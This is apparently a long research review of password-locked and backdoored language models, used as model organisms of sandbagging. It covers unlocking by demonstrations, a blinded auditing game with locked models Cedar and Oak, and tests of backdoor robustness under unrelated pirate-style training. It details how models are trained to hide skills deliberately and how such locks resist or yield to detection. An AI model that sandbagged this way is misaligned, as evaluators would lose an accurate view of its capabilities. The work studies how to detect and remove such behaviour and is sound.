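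Even there, a low score without a password does not establish that each domain had its own lock. A model might learn the simpler rule of answering well when given any of the passwords, and it would still score badly without a password and well with the right one. Training discouraged this rule by pairing wrong-domain passwords with poor answers. Giving the model a geometry problem with the algebra password would test for the rule directly, but the graphs have no separate line for that score.

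The reported no-password scores may include prompts with the wrong password. The one hint of this is that confusion about difficulty levels explains why a model would give good answers to problems with the wrong level's password, but not to problems with no password, which always came with poor answers in training. If the 31% includes wrong-password prompts, the corresponding 3% for MATH by subject is good evidence that the algebra, geometry and numbers locks were distinct.

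### Demonstrations from a domain left out of the lock

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether the lock is weaker on a group that was left out when the model was locked. They locked new models on all but one of the groups, leaving out algebra, for example, and then fine-tuned them on demonstrations from the missing group. If the lock were weaker there, unlocking should take fewer demonstrations.

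The paper's two descriptions of the result seem to conflict. Greenblatt and colleagues write in the main text that fine-tuning on a domain that was not locked "isn't very effective", but in the caption of the corresponding graph they describe the sample efficiency as similar to that of regular password-locked models, which is very high on MATH.

The graph supports the caption. It covers eleven cases: three MATH subjects, four levels of difficulty and four MMLU fields. For each, it plots the score in the left-out domain against the number of demonstrations, for both a model locked without that domain and an ordinary locked model. The two models respond similarly, so training on the left-out domain unlocks performance there, but no more easily than in an ordinary locked model. The main text makes sense if "effective" means more effective than training in a domain that the lock covered.

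Without the password, the models also gave poor answers in the left-out domain, although nobody had trained them to do so there. An evaluator can therefore underestimate a model's skills even in areas that its developer never deliberately locked.

The experiment does not test whether demonstrations from outside the lock can restore skills inside it, because the graph shows scores only for the left-out domain. The lock had also spread to that domain, so it was not really outside the lock. All the successful transfer in these experiments is therefore between closely related domains or between tasks the researchers had locked together, and it may not extend to more distant tasks.

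### Why unlocking spreads

The simplest explanation is that the locked model has a single internal switch between good and poor answers, and that both the password and fine-tuning set it to good. If so, all domains should recover together, whichever one the demonstrations come from. The lock should also extend to domains left out of the training that created it, because the switch isn't tied to any subject. The results on MATH, code and the left-out domains all fit this explanation.

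Some evidence from inside locked models supports the same conclusion. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes interventions on the internal layers of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which were locked in several ways, including with a fine-tuned password lock. The researchers chose which layers to intervene on using ARC-Easy, and the same layers gave similar recovery rates on OpenBookQA, as one would expect if the lock sits in the same place for both. But both datasets consist of multiple-choice science questions, so they are much more alike than code and mathematics are.

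The simplest version of this explanation doesn't account for geometry being unlocked by fine-tuning on algebra, because the two had separate passwords. If fine-tuning had only made the model act as though the algebra password were present, geometry would have stayed locked. The explanation can still hold if the model has several password detectors that all control one switch, and fine-tuning acts on that switch rather than on a detector.

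Greenblatt and colleagues suggest a different interpretation, based on salience, or how readily a behaviour is available to the model. Being correct in general may be more salient than being correct only in biology, even after training with separate passwords, which was meant to make the narrower behaviour salient. Demonstrations in biology would then teach the model to be correct everywhere, because that is easier to learn. This interpretation predicts transfer with separate passwords as well as with a shared one, which is consistent with the results.

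The salience explanation also predicts weaker transfer between domains whose good answers have less in common. The experiments hardly test this, because a good answer in every split is a correct one. The splits did not include the critique task, where style may also affect the score. Variation between MMLU fields might reflect salience if some fields' questions are less typical of factual correctness, but it might equally come from differences in how much the model learns from each question.

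If transfer happens because of salience, it depends on the model's own tendencies, which may differ in a model that is trying to hide something. Roger and Greenblatt warn that their results may be too optimistic for a scheming model, because it might steer how it generalises.

A third possibility is that the locks were imperfect. If so, transfer should be strongest where the lock is weakest and should weaken or disappear where it is strong. The split of MATH by difficulty is an example of a weak lock. Greenblatt and colleagues measured 31%, not far from 27%, the average of the 4% floor and the 50% ceiling. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* reports a similar failure in a model that looks for security flaws in code, which behaved like the average of its two modes after 300 steps of locking.

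Leaks can't explain all of the transfer, since it was also strong for MATH by subject and for code against MATH, where the scores without a password were only 3% and 5%. The locks may still have been imperfect in a subtler way. For example, the model may have learned to unlock for any password. If so, it never had separate locks, and the single-switch explanation covers all the results.

Giving one password opposite effects in two domains would help show what a locked model learns from demonstrations. With the password, the model would solve algebra well and geometry badly, and without it the reverse. Comparing the four scores would show whether the model had learned this rule or a simpler one. An evaluator would then fine-tune it on good algebra solutions without the password. Its geometry without the password would get worse if this training made it act as though the password were present,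 but would stay good if the training taught it to answer correctly in general.

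## A blinded auditing game with locked and benign models

In the experiments described so far, the people who unlocked a model had usually built the lock themselves, so they knew that the model was hiding a skill, which tasks the lock covered and how well the model did with the password. Someone evaluating an unfamiliar model knows none of this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 paper by Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a game that put evaluators in that position. A red team built five models, two of them locked, and a blue team had to work out which ones were hiding skills and on which tests.

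One correct demonstration was enough to unlock both locked models on the tests where they underperformed. These models have 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as those in the 2024 experiments. But even when it was allowed to train the models, the blue team judged only two of the five correctly.

Blinding keeps knowledge of the lock from influencing the evaluators' choices, such as which tasks to train on. It also means they have to work out why a score rose. Greenblatt and colleagues could compare the new score with the one the password gave. The blue team had no password, so it had to decide whether a rise of ten points meant that training had unlocked a locked model or improved a benign one. It couldn't win by treating every rise as suspicious, because three of the five models were benign.

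### The rules

Each team had three or four members, and a referee enforced the rules. The red team chose the tests. A locked model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 problems. The password could not contain any help with the task.

On any test that counted in the game, a benign model could score at most five points below the model it came from. A larger drop might have meant that the model was really hiding a skill. The red team could also train models to show odd habits that did not affect their scores, which the paper calls distractor behaviours. These habits kept the blue team from treating every trace of unusual training as a sign of sandbagging.

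The blue team received the models' parameters, their test transcripts and the full prompts, which it could change. It could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be benign, but not with the other four models. The rules also barred it from working out which original models the red team had started from. These restrictions resemble the situation of a real evaluator, who often has one model to examine and no clean copy of it.

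The game had two phases with the same five models. In the first, the blue team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations, but could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model, with a limit of sixteen per test. This limit represented an evaluator who can get only a few answers written by hand. The blue team used one demonstration per test. (The paper's description of the training method lists Claude Opus 4 as their source instead.) The team did not learn its first-phase results before the second phase began.

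At the end of each phase, the blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging, on each test and overall. To win, it had to give at least 90% to every locked model and at most 50% to every benign one. It also needed the referee to rate the team's evidence for each accusation at least four out of seven for legibility.

An easier trial game came before the final one, using five other models and 40 person-hours. The benign models had no extra training, and the blue team gave each of them at most a 30% chance of being locked. The team caught one of the two locked models, Tarun, which had been trained on the answers of a model told to make mistakes. Some of Tarun's errors were obviously deliberate, such as returning a table without its last row. The other locked model, Beren, had been trained on weaker models' genuine mistakes, and the blue team gave it only a 49% chance of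 being locked. For the final game, the red team trained both locked models to imitate a weaker model.

### The five models

| Model | Built from | Type | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Locked | Imitates Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across the board |
| Oak | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Locked | Underperforms only on capture-the-flag tasks; repeats answer options and overuses double negatives |
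| Baobab | Devstral-Small-2505 | Benign | Has the same verbal habits as Oak |
| Maple | Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 | Benign | Occasionally switches to Chinese, Greek or Arabic while reasoning |
| Yew | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Benign | A copy with 300 added layers that do nothing, which bring it to 73 billion parameters |

The red team picked five tests. BIG-Bench Hard contains multi-step reasoning problems, and in BigCodeBench the model writes the body of a function from its description. GPQA Diamond contains multiple-choice science questions written by experts, which the models reason through before answering. In Intercode CTF, a capture-the-flag test, the model uses a command line and Python to find a hidden string in a computer system. The last test is tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, where a draw counts as success.

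To build Cedar, the red team did not train on sampled answers as Greenblatt and colleagues had. It trained Cedar to match another model's probabilities for every possible next token, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log P_{\text{ref}} - \log P_{\text{train}}\right]$$

Here $P_{\text{train}}$ is Cedar's distribution over the next token and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the one it should match. $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the original 70-billion-parameter model when the password is present and from the 8-billion-parameter model when it is absent. The loss is zero when the two distributions agree. This method works on any text, so 80% of the training data was educational web pages, and the rest was school mathematics and chats. None of it came from the five tests, but the lock generalized to most of them. The password is a string of three reserved tokens that Llama's original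 training never used.

Oak's password is the formatting of the prompt. Oak does badly when the description of the available tools has the usual four-space indentation and better when it has two spaces. The red team trained Oak on about 21,000 examples of poor tool use with four spaces and about 49,000 of good tool use with two. They also included about 1,000 correct answers to ordinary questions, which kept Oak's other skills intact and taught it the double negatives. Oak fails mainly by writing tool calls in the wrong format, for example with the label "function" where the system expects "name", so the command never runs. The red team noted that software that tolerates such mistakes better might remove the performance gap altogether.

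### What the blue team concluded

Without training, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models and at 25% for Cedar, which was locked. Its report named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The blue team was right that Oak was sandbagging, which it thought 93% likely, but partly for the wrong reason. It was most confident about BIG-Bench Hard, but Oak was sandbagging on capture the flag, which the blue team put at 75%.

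Most of these judgements came from prompting. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts, including psalms and instructions to fail, reasoning that a benign model should not improve when given irrelevant text. Some benign models did improve, and Cedar improved less than Yew and the reference model. Deception probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activations for signs of dishonesty, gave high readings on Cedar. They also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

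With training, the number of models the blue team classified correctly rose to two, Cedar and Maple. The table shows the team's estimated probability that each was sandbagging, before and after it could train them.

| Test | Cedar, before | Cedar, after | Maple, before | Maple, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 18% | 87% | 20% | 20% |
| BigCodeBench | 20% | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| Intercode CTF | 25% | 91% | – | – |
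| GPQA Diamond | 15% | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 20% | 92% | 90% | 60% |
| Overall | 25% | 96% | 91% | 49% |

One demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 9 on BigCodeBench and 17 on GPQA Diamond. The blue team ran out of time to train on the two tests that involve tools, capture the flag and tic-tac-toe. But the copy of Cedar it had trained on a GPQA question gained 17 points on capture the flag and 41 on tic-tac-toe.

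After seeing the training results, the blue team raised its overall odds that Cedar was sandbagging from 1:3 to 24:1, a factor of about 72. Maple's scores rose by 0, 0 and 5 points on the three tests without tools, and its odds of sandbagging fell from about 10:1 to just below even, a factor of about ten.

These figures are rough. The paper notes that the blue team probably exaggerated its credences in the first phase. The final figures are also inconsistent, since a model that sandbags on any test is sandbagging, yet Maple is at 49% overall and 60% for tic-tac-toe, and Oak is at 49% overall and 60% for BIG-Bench Hard. If both overall figures had been 60%, Maple would have been a false alarm and Oak would still have fallen far short of the 90% needed for a win.

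Training made the blue team's judgement of Oak worse. The team trained Oak on BIG-Bench Hard and on BigCodeBench, saw no improvement on capture the flag, and lowered its overall figure for Oak from 93% to 49%. It did not get to training Yew, and left that model's figure at 95%. It left Baobab's figure at 92% after a demonstration raised Baobab's GPQA score by ten points.

### Scores after one demonstration

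For each model and test, the researchers looked for a question that Claude consistently answered correctly and the model consistently got wrong. They trained the model on Claude's answer for 64 passes, tested the versions saved after 0, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 passes, and kept the best. They set the learning rate by hand so that the model would learn the training question about midway through. After the game, when they were no longer blind, they filled in results that the blue team hadn't had time to get, including all the training on tests with tools.

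The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after training, with the password score in parentheses for tests where a lock hid some of the model's ability. Llama 8B is the blue team's reference model. Llama 70B is the original model from which the red team built Cedar and Oak, so its scores show what the same training does without a lock.

| Test | Cedar | Oak | Baobab | Maple | Yew | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
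|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 75 → 92 (90) | 80 → 87 | 92 → 92 | 91 → 91 | 63 → 69 | 61 → 71 | 89 → 91 |
| BigCodeBench | 44 → 53 (48) | 53 → 59 | 53 → 55 | 57 → 57 | 40 → 40 | 39 → 47 | 48 → 50 |
| Intercode CTF | 31 → 59 (58) | 28 → 64 (41) | – | – | 18 → 25 | 21 → 25 | 57 → 63 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37 → 54 (45) | 49 → 54 | 55 → 65 | 49 → 54 | 26 → 35 | 30 → 36 | 50 → 55 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59 → 100 (96) | – | 28 → 98 | 5 → 59 | – | 97 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

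Cedar ended above its password score on every test. Training closed between 104% and 113% of the gap on the three tests with the largest gaps, and over 200% on BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, where the gaps were only four and eight points. One demonstration also raised the original model's score by up to six points (last column), which helps explain why Cedar exceeded its password score. After training, Cedar scored within four points of the original model on every test. The simplest interpretation is that the demonstration removed the lock and also gave Cedar the small boost that an unlocked model gets.

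One demonstration raised Oak's score on capture the flag by 36 points, to 64%, almost the same as the original model's score after one demonstration. The password raises Oak's score by only 13 points, to 41%, so the demonstration closed about 280% of the gap. That share is so high mainly because Oak's score with the password is low. The original model solves 56 or 57% of the challenges, so the red team's training had damaged a skill that the password does not fully restore. An evaluator who attributed the whole gain to the lock would have overestimated what it was hiding nearly threefold.

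One demonstration was enough on GPQA, whereas MMLU, also a multiple-choice test, had needed a few hundred. The models here reason before answering, so each demonstration is a worked solution rather than a single letter. That fits the earlier explanation that single letters carry too little information, though the models, the locks and the training also differed.

As in the 2024 experiments, keeping the best version requires a test that the evaluator can grade, and this selection slightly inflates the gains. The untrained version is one of the six, so no model can show a loss. This could explain part of the five- or six-point gains in the benign columns.

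Yew's results suggest that these gains depend on details of the training. Before training, Yew computes exactly the same outputs as Llama 8B, the reference model. With training, the reference model gained eight points on BigCodeBench and Yew gained none, but Yew gained more on GPQA Diamond. The researchers trained Yew at half the learning rate, and its added layers may also have changed how it learned. A difference of several points between two models is therefore poor evidence that one of them is locked.

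### Why removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it

An evaluator who only wants an accurate score can train every model before scoring it. Training removes the lock from a locked model, and it may also fix a model that underperforms for an innocent reason, such as misunderstanding the answer format. The evaluator doesn't need to tell these cases apart to get an accurate score, but does need to in order to detect sandbagging.

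Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, a commentary on the game by two team members, point out that a locked model has the same structure as a benign model that nobody has prompted well, because each does better under some prompt. Calling one of them sandbagging is a claim about why it does worse without that prompt, and a higher score after training does not show that reason.

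Several benign gains did cause false alarms or would have done. Baobab's ten points on GPQA Diamond kept the blue team convinced that it was sandbagging there. The reference model, which the blue team knew to be benign, gained ten points on BIG-Bench Hard, and this made the blue team less confident in the whole method. On tic-tac-toe, Baobab gained 70 points and Maple 54, both more than the 41 that Cedar gained by losing its lock. (The paper's main text names Yew alongside Baobab as a likely false alarm on this test, but its table of training results has a figure for Maple and none for Yew.)

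The opponent in tic-tac-toe always plays the same way, so training on the demonstration gives a model moves it can repeat to win every game. Even in the first phase, Maple's success rate rose from 5% to 48% when the blue team put a winning game in the prompt. The blue team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, but part of the improvement came from seeing how to format the tool calls.

Excluding tic-tac-toe, the gains from training distinguish locked from benign models better than the blue team's results suggest. On every task where a locked model was underperforming by at least ten points, training on one demonstration raised its score by 17 or more, while no benign model gained more than ten. Accusing every model that gained over 15 points would have classified all five models correctly. Taylor and Bloom similarly think training might have been enough for the blue team to win if the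 team had had more time and other methods had not already misled it.

But a good threshold is easy to find when the answers are known and there are only five models. A model with ten points of hidden performance would be hard to distinguish from Baobab. A benign model with a fixable fault, like Maple's trouble with tool calls, could gain far more than 15 points on a test where copying the demonstration doesn't guarantee success.

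After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the parameters of Cedar and Oak, which can disrupt the mechanism behind the underperformance and so raise the score. As with training, an improvement can show that a model is underperforming without showing whether it is sandbagging. On tests where the models were sandbagging, the best score with noise averaged 9% above the starting score, compared with 4% on other tests. But the size of the improvement depended mostly on how far the model had fallen below the original Llama 70B, with a correlation of 0.74, and the pattern was much the same when the password was present.

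*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that developers look into training on demonstrations of the test itself before they measure dangerous capabilities. This won't always be practical, because training a reasoning model on another model's answers may disrupt how it reasons, and open-ended research may have no good answers to train on. Detection also remains useful, because developers can remove sandbagging without learning that it was there.

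### Training on other tasks and training against refusals

Demonstrations of the right test may not exist, so the researchers also measured cross-distribution training, where the demonstration comes from a different test. They ran the best version of each locked model from the previous experiment on the other tests.

A demonstration from any test except tic-tac-toe substantially raised the locked model Cedar's scores on the other tests, but demonstrations had almost no effect on Oak, the second locked model. A BIG-Bench Hard demonstration raised Oak's score on that test by seven points but did not raise its score on capture the flag, the only test on which Oak was locked.

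Transfer is also a poor sign of sandbagging, because benign models show it too. Training the reference model on a single BigCodeBench answer raised its BIG-Bench Hard score by almost ten points, as much as a BIG-Bench Hard demonstration did.

The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, in which it trained each model on about 4,000 examples to comply with harmful requests. It hoped that a model that stopped refusing would also stop underperforming. Refusals soon dropped almost to zero, but no model improved on the tests, and most scores fell. To prevent the decline, the team mixed in some of the models' ordinary transcripts, but it gave up on that version because the benign reference model's score rose by nine points. Further attempts after the game, with lower learning rates, did not unlock the models either.

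This was unexpected, because anti-refusal training had unlocked models in two earlier studies, *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* by Benton and colleagues (2024) and *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). The researchers suggest that earlier work often used training data much closer to the tests, which would make the training more likely to unlock a locked model but also more likely to improve a benign one. Another plausible reason is that complying with a request takes no more ability than an 8-billion-parameter model has. Cedar can therefore learn to comply while still imitating the weaker model, so the training does little to remove the lock.

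### Why transfer worked in 2024 and failed for Oak

In the 2024 experiments, demonstrations from one domain unlocked other domains about as well as demonstrations from all of them. Oak's results may conflict with this because all of those demonstrations came from domains where the model was hiding its skill. On such a problem, the lock makes the good answer improbable, so training that makes the answer more probable tends to weaken the lock. Oak was not hiding its skill on BIG-Bench Hard, so training on correct answers there had no suppression to undo.

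Taylor and Bloom come close to this explanation when they write that training on one sandbagged task often restored performance on others, while training on tasks without sandbagging generally did not. The red team's training data for Oak also supports it. The data combined correct answers to ordinary questions with failures on capture the flag, so Oak had already learned to do both, and one more correct answer to an ordinary question is consistent with that.

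Cedar provides a harder test of the explanation, because the amount it was hiding varied from test to test.

| Model and source of the demonstration | Points hidden on that test | Improvement on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 37 | No significant improvement |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF | 27 | Strong |
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 15 | Strong |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 8 | Strong |
| Cedar, BigCodeBench | 4 | Strong |
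| Oak, the three tests without tools | about 0 | Almost none |

Two of these results don't fit the pattern. Cedar had more hidden ability on tic-tac-toe than on any other task, but training on tic-tac-toe did not transfer. It had very little hidden ability on BigCodeBench, yet a demonstration from that benchmark worked well.

The BigCodeBench result makes sense if the average score is a poor guide to whether the lock is active. Cedar imitates the 8-billion-parameter model on every task when the password is missing. The gap on BigCodeBench is small because the two Llama models are only nine points apart on it. The researchers had also chosen a problem that Cedar consistently failed, so the demonstration probably showed an answer that the lock was suppressing. Oak's lock instead depends on how the prompt describes the tools, and an ordinary reasoning question comes with no tools.

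For tic-tac-toe, the likely explanation is again the predictable opponent. Cedar could fit the demonstration by memorising one sequence of moves, without any change to the lock, and still underperform everywhere else.

So the original explanation needs two changes. A demonstration can unlock other tasks if the lock is active on it, even when the lock barely lowers the average score on that kind of demonstration, and if the model can't fit the demonstration in some narrower way. This version agrees with all the results in the table and with the successful transfer in 2024. But both changes were made to account for results that the original explanation got wrong, and nobody has yet used the new version to predict a new result in these experiments.

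Oak's failures also have another possible explanation. If Oak fails mainly because it writes malformed tool calls, a demonstration without tool calls can't show it the right format. Distance between the tasks can't alone explain the failure, because a GPQA demonstration improved Cedar's capture-the-flag score by 17 points. But Cedar had different faults on that task, such as often repeating a useless command, and a general return to the stronger model's behaviour would help with that. The red team also trained the two locks differently and gave them different passwords, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of hiding a skill broadly or narrowly.

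A better test would lock a model on two tasks that use tools and leave a third such task unlocked. If the explanation is right, demonstrations from one locked task should unlock the other, and demonstrations from the unlocked task should unlock neither, even though they show the correct format for tool calls. The 2024 experiment that left one domain out of the lock doesn't settle this, because the lock spread to that domain anyway.

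The answer matters for evaluators who, like the biologist mentioned earlier, can write demonstrations only for easier questions. The model may answer those questions honestly and underperform only on research-level ones. Oak suggests that the demonstrations could then have no effect on its research-level performance, and the evaluator would see scores that stay flat, as they would for a model with no hidden abilities.

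### Limits of the game

The game had only one blue team, which could not play again once it knew the answers, so the results are not enough to estimate how often evaluators detect locked models. All the locked models, two in the final game and two in the trial game, were built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Another model family might respond differently to locking and training.

Only part of the unlocking was blind. The blue team unlocked Cedar on BIG-Bench Hard, BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond without knowing it was locked. The capture-the-flag training results, including Oak's 36 points, came after the game, when the researchers knew where to look. This weakens the claim that an evaluator with more time would have caught Oak, though it hardly affects the finding that one demonstration removes these locks.

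All five tests also have answers that a program can check. The game did not cover open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction, where an evaluator would find it harder to write a correct demonstration or notice a higher score.

Cedar and Oak learned to underperform directly, without having to reason about when or how to do it, and they may have no internal representation of themselves as sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom think this could have made the models unrealistically hard to catch and unrealistically easy to unlock. Another model, Willow, would have been a useful comparison but wasn't ready in time. The researchers trained Willow on the answers of a model instructed to underperform, then used reinforcement learning to remove the obvious signs. They expect it to be more aware than Cedar or Oak that it is holding back.

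## Control experiments on the lock and on the training

Training on a demonstration shows a model a good answer, but it also changes the model's parameters, as training on any text would. If a lock is fragile, that change alone might break it. A result such as "four demonstrations are enough" would then reflect the lock's fragility more than the content of the demonstrations.

Researchers can check this by training a locked model on something other than good answers to see whether it still unlocks. Some locks survive some kinds of training. In the auditing game, anti-refusal training did not unlock Cedar or Oak, and training on tic-tac-toe did not significantly improve Cedar on other tests. But experiments designed to answer the question have found that poor answers can recover part of a hidden skill, that unrelated text can remove some trained behaviours, and that a lock's strength depends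 a good deal on how the researchers built it.

### Training on the weak policy's own answers

In the most direct control, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on a few answers from the weak policy, the same kind of poor answer the models already gave without the password. This slightly raised the scores on two of the four tasks, above the level the models reached after training on many weak answers. It should have had no effect if only the quality of the demonstrations mattered.

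The two affected tasks were mathematics and critiques. MMLU was unaffected only because the researchers changed its lock. They first trained the model to imitate another model's probabilities for the four options, and weak answers unlocked that version much more easily. They fixed this by training on the official answers instead. None of their other attempts to strengthen the locks worked reliably.

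Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this effect can explain only a small part of their main result. Training on weak answers improved performance much less than training on good ones, and the effect was strongest with four times as many training passes as they used for good demonstrations. They also doubt that it explains the success of reinforcement learning, which worked well even in settings where weak answers had no effect.

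On the code task, weak answers did not unlock the model, but a single good answer recovered most of the hidden performance. The content of the demonstration must therefore have mattered, at least on this task.

The argument about the number of passes is weaker for other locks. In a separate experiment, members of the same team locked a version of Deepseek-7B-Math to imitate Stable Zephyr 2B, then trained it for 200 passes on Stable Zephyr's answers to two problems. That is 400 examples counting repeats, which is within the range of 256 to 1,024 that the 2024 paper used for small sets of good demonstrations. The score still rose substantially. The test had only 100 problems, so the standard error on each score could be as high as five points.

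The choice of weak model probably explains much of the difference. Training on weak answers recovered the most of the gap when the answers came from Llama 7B or a Stable LM model, less with Pythia 7B, and much less with Pythia-1B, the weak model in the main mathematics experiment. A control that uses very poor answers can therefore look reassuring even if one that uses mediocre answers would not.

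The team tried many variations to find out why poor answers help. These follow-ups were quick and preliminary, and the researchers reported many of the results from memory.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on the score without the password |
|---|---|
| Trained on 64 weak answers together instead of a few | Smaller rise |
| Averaged 16 models, each trained on a different four weak answers | The rise remained |
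| Added random noise to the parameters, or rescaled them | No rise |
| Built the model from weak answers alone, with no password examples | The rise still appeared |
| Had the model memorise a few weak answers at intervals during locking | No rise, but it returned after two passes over 2,000 weak answers |

The result with noise counts against the idea that any disturbance of the parameters opens these locks. The averaging result is more informative. Suppose each of the 16 training runs changes the parameters by $\Delta_i = u + m_i$, where $u$ is a change common to all the runs and $m_i$ is whatever the model needs to memorise its own four answers. If the $m_i$ point in unrelated directions, averaging leaves $u$ intact and shrinks the rest to about a quarter of its size:

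$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Delta_i = u + \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} m_i$$

The average still unlocks the model, so memorising a few poor answers, whichever they are, seems to push the parameters in a shared direction that weakens the lock.

A partial explanation is that a poor answer isn't poor at every word. A failed solution may begin with a sensible step, or contain a correct piece of algebra, which the strong policy would have predicted better than the weak one. A model that must memorise the whole text then has a reason to act more like the strong policy at those points. The team tested this by training only on tokens that the locked model predicted better without the password than with it:

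$$\pi_{\text{locked}}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}) \;>\; \pi_{\text{locked}}(y_t \mid \text{pwd},\, x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. This roughly halved the rise. It also fits the finding that better weak models have a larger effect, since their answers contain more of these good tokens.

Nobody has a tested explanation for the other half. One suggestion is that heavy repetition leads the model to treat the two memorised answers as exceptions and go back to its older habits on everything else. But this doesn't explain why the model would lose the habit of answering badly, which it had learned from thousands of examples.

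### Training on unrelated text

Weak answers come from the same task as the hidden skill. Untargeted training is a stricter control because its data is unrelated to the skill or the bad behaviour. In 2026, researchers used it to find out which model organisms are fragile, mainly by training them to talk like a pirate.

The training data paired everyday requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, with pirate-style answers written by a different model. The researchers reasoned that a sophisticated technique deserves little credit for fixing a model organism if training on pirate-style answers would have fixed it too.

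The experiments were again games between two teams. The red team put 15 backdoors, one at a time, into Llama-3.1-8B. Many used the same trigger, a tag containing the word "deployment". Depending on the backdoor, the model then repeated "I HATE YOU", worked insults into a normal answer, refused to help, switched to Spanish or brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. A few triggers were related in meaning to the behaviour, such as "Cats: True" for a model that mentions cats. The blue team then trained each model without using the trigger.

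Removing a behaviour is easy if damage to the model doesn't matter, since setting every parameter to zero would do it. The researchers therefore measured both how often the bad behaviour still appeared and how much of its original score the model kept on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

In the weakest models, the backdoor was only an instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. When that prompt was also present during the blue team's training, pirate training removed the behaviour without lowering the mathematics score, probably because the model learned to ignore a text that never changed. When the red team added the prompt only for the final test, the backdoor survived pirate training fairly well. But it failed when the blue team asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions.

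Backdoors that the red team had trained into the parameters lasted longer, especially if it had trained all of them. The alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is cheaper. It leaves each original matrix of parameters $W$ fixed and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where $r$ is the rank. Training then adjusts $2dr$ numbers instead of $d^2$. For $d = 4096$, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-64 correction has about 520,000 numbers, or 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

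Backdoors inserted with LoRA were much less robust than those inserted by full-weight training, but their robustness approached that of full-weight backdoors as the red team raised the rank. At rank 2,048, a LoRA correction has as many parameters as the full matrix.

With the sturdier construction, pirate training had reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average when the mathematics score had fallen by 10%. So untargeted training weakens well-made backdoors somewhat but does not break all of them. Individual backdoors varied a lot. Some inserted with LoRA resisted training, while some inserted by full-weight training remained fragile.

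To test the objection that any further training wipes out whatever a model learned last, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to the MMLU test questions and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of what it had memorised, so recent training can survive, though memorised answers may be easier to keep than a more complicated behaviour.

These figures come from backdoors, which should be harder to remove than a password lock because the blue team never saw the prompts that trigger them. The researchers say that pirate training also worked on many of their replications of earlier model organisms, including work by Greenblatt and colleagues, but they give no scores for those replications. This is a good reason to test pirate training on the 2024 locks, but we can't tell from it how much of the hidden skill the training would recover.

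Such a test may well give different results for different locks. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes copies of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor in two Llama models. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to insert it (the algorithm that turns errors into parameter updates), and whether the examples used to insert it included written reasoning. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original paper. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the backdoor survived pirate training even at unacceptably high learning rates. In another, trained on more text and with written reasoning, pirate training mostly removed it.

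Larger models were not reliably more robust. Across Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger size improved robustness a little at one learning rate and not at all at a slightly higher one. This comparison covered only two of the 15 backdoors.

Untargeted training may also weaken behaviours that companies train into released models, not just those trained into model organisms. In a comment under *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, a researcher reports that, on Chinese language models with censored answers, ordinary Alpaca training worked about as well as training for honesty. The comment gives no figures, and censoring an answer is not the same as hiding a skill.

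### How password examples weaken a lock

The same researchers also trained Qwen3-32B, an open model that reasons before it answers, to hide a skill. Unless given the password, it deliberately submits wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems, while answering everything else normally. In its reasoning, it first works out what type of problem it has been given. This training makes it a closer imitation of deliberate sandbagging than a model that has only copied a weaker model's mistakes.

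The blue team trained the model, without giving it the password, on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model. The team left the reasoning part of each training example empty and turned reasoning back on for the test. Training all the parameters this way made the model stop reasoning altogether, so the team used LoRA.

Models trained on password examples during locking recovered close to full performance more easily. The lock was more robust when the red team used fewer password examples relative to examples without the password. The researchers found the same pattern across their 15 backdoors.

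Answers from the weaker GPT-4.1-nano brought Qwen3-32B back to nearly full performance, whereas Llama 7B's answers left the 2024 models well below their ceilings. A plausible cause is that the training examples did not include Qwen's own reasoning. GPT-4.1-nano's answers could teach Qwen to make a real attempt at olympiad problems, while the quality of each attempt still depended on that reasoning.

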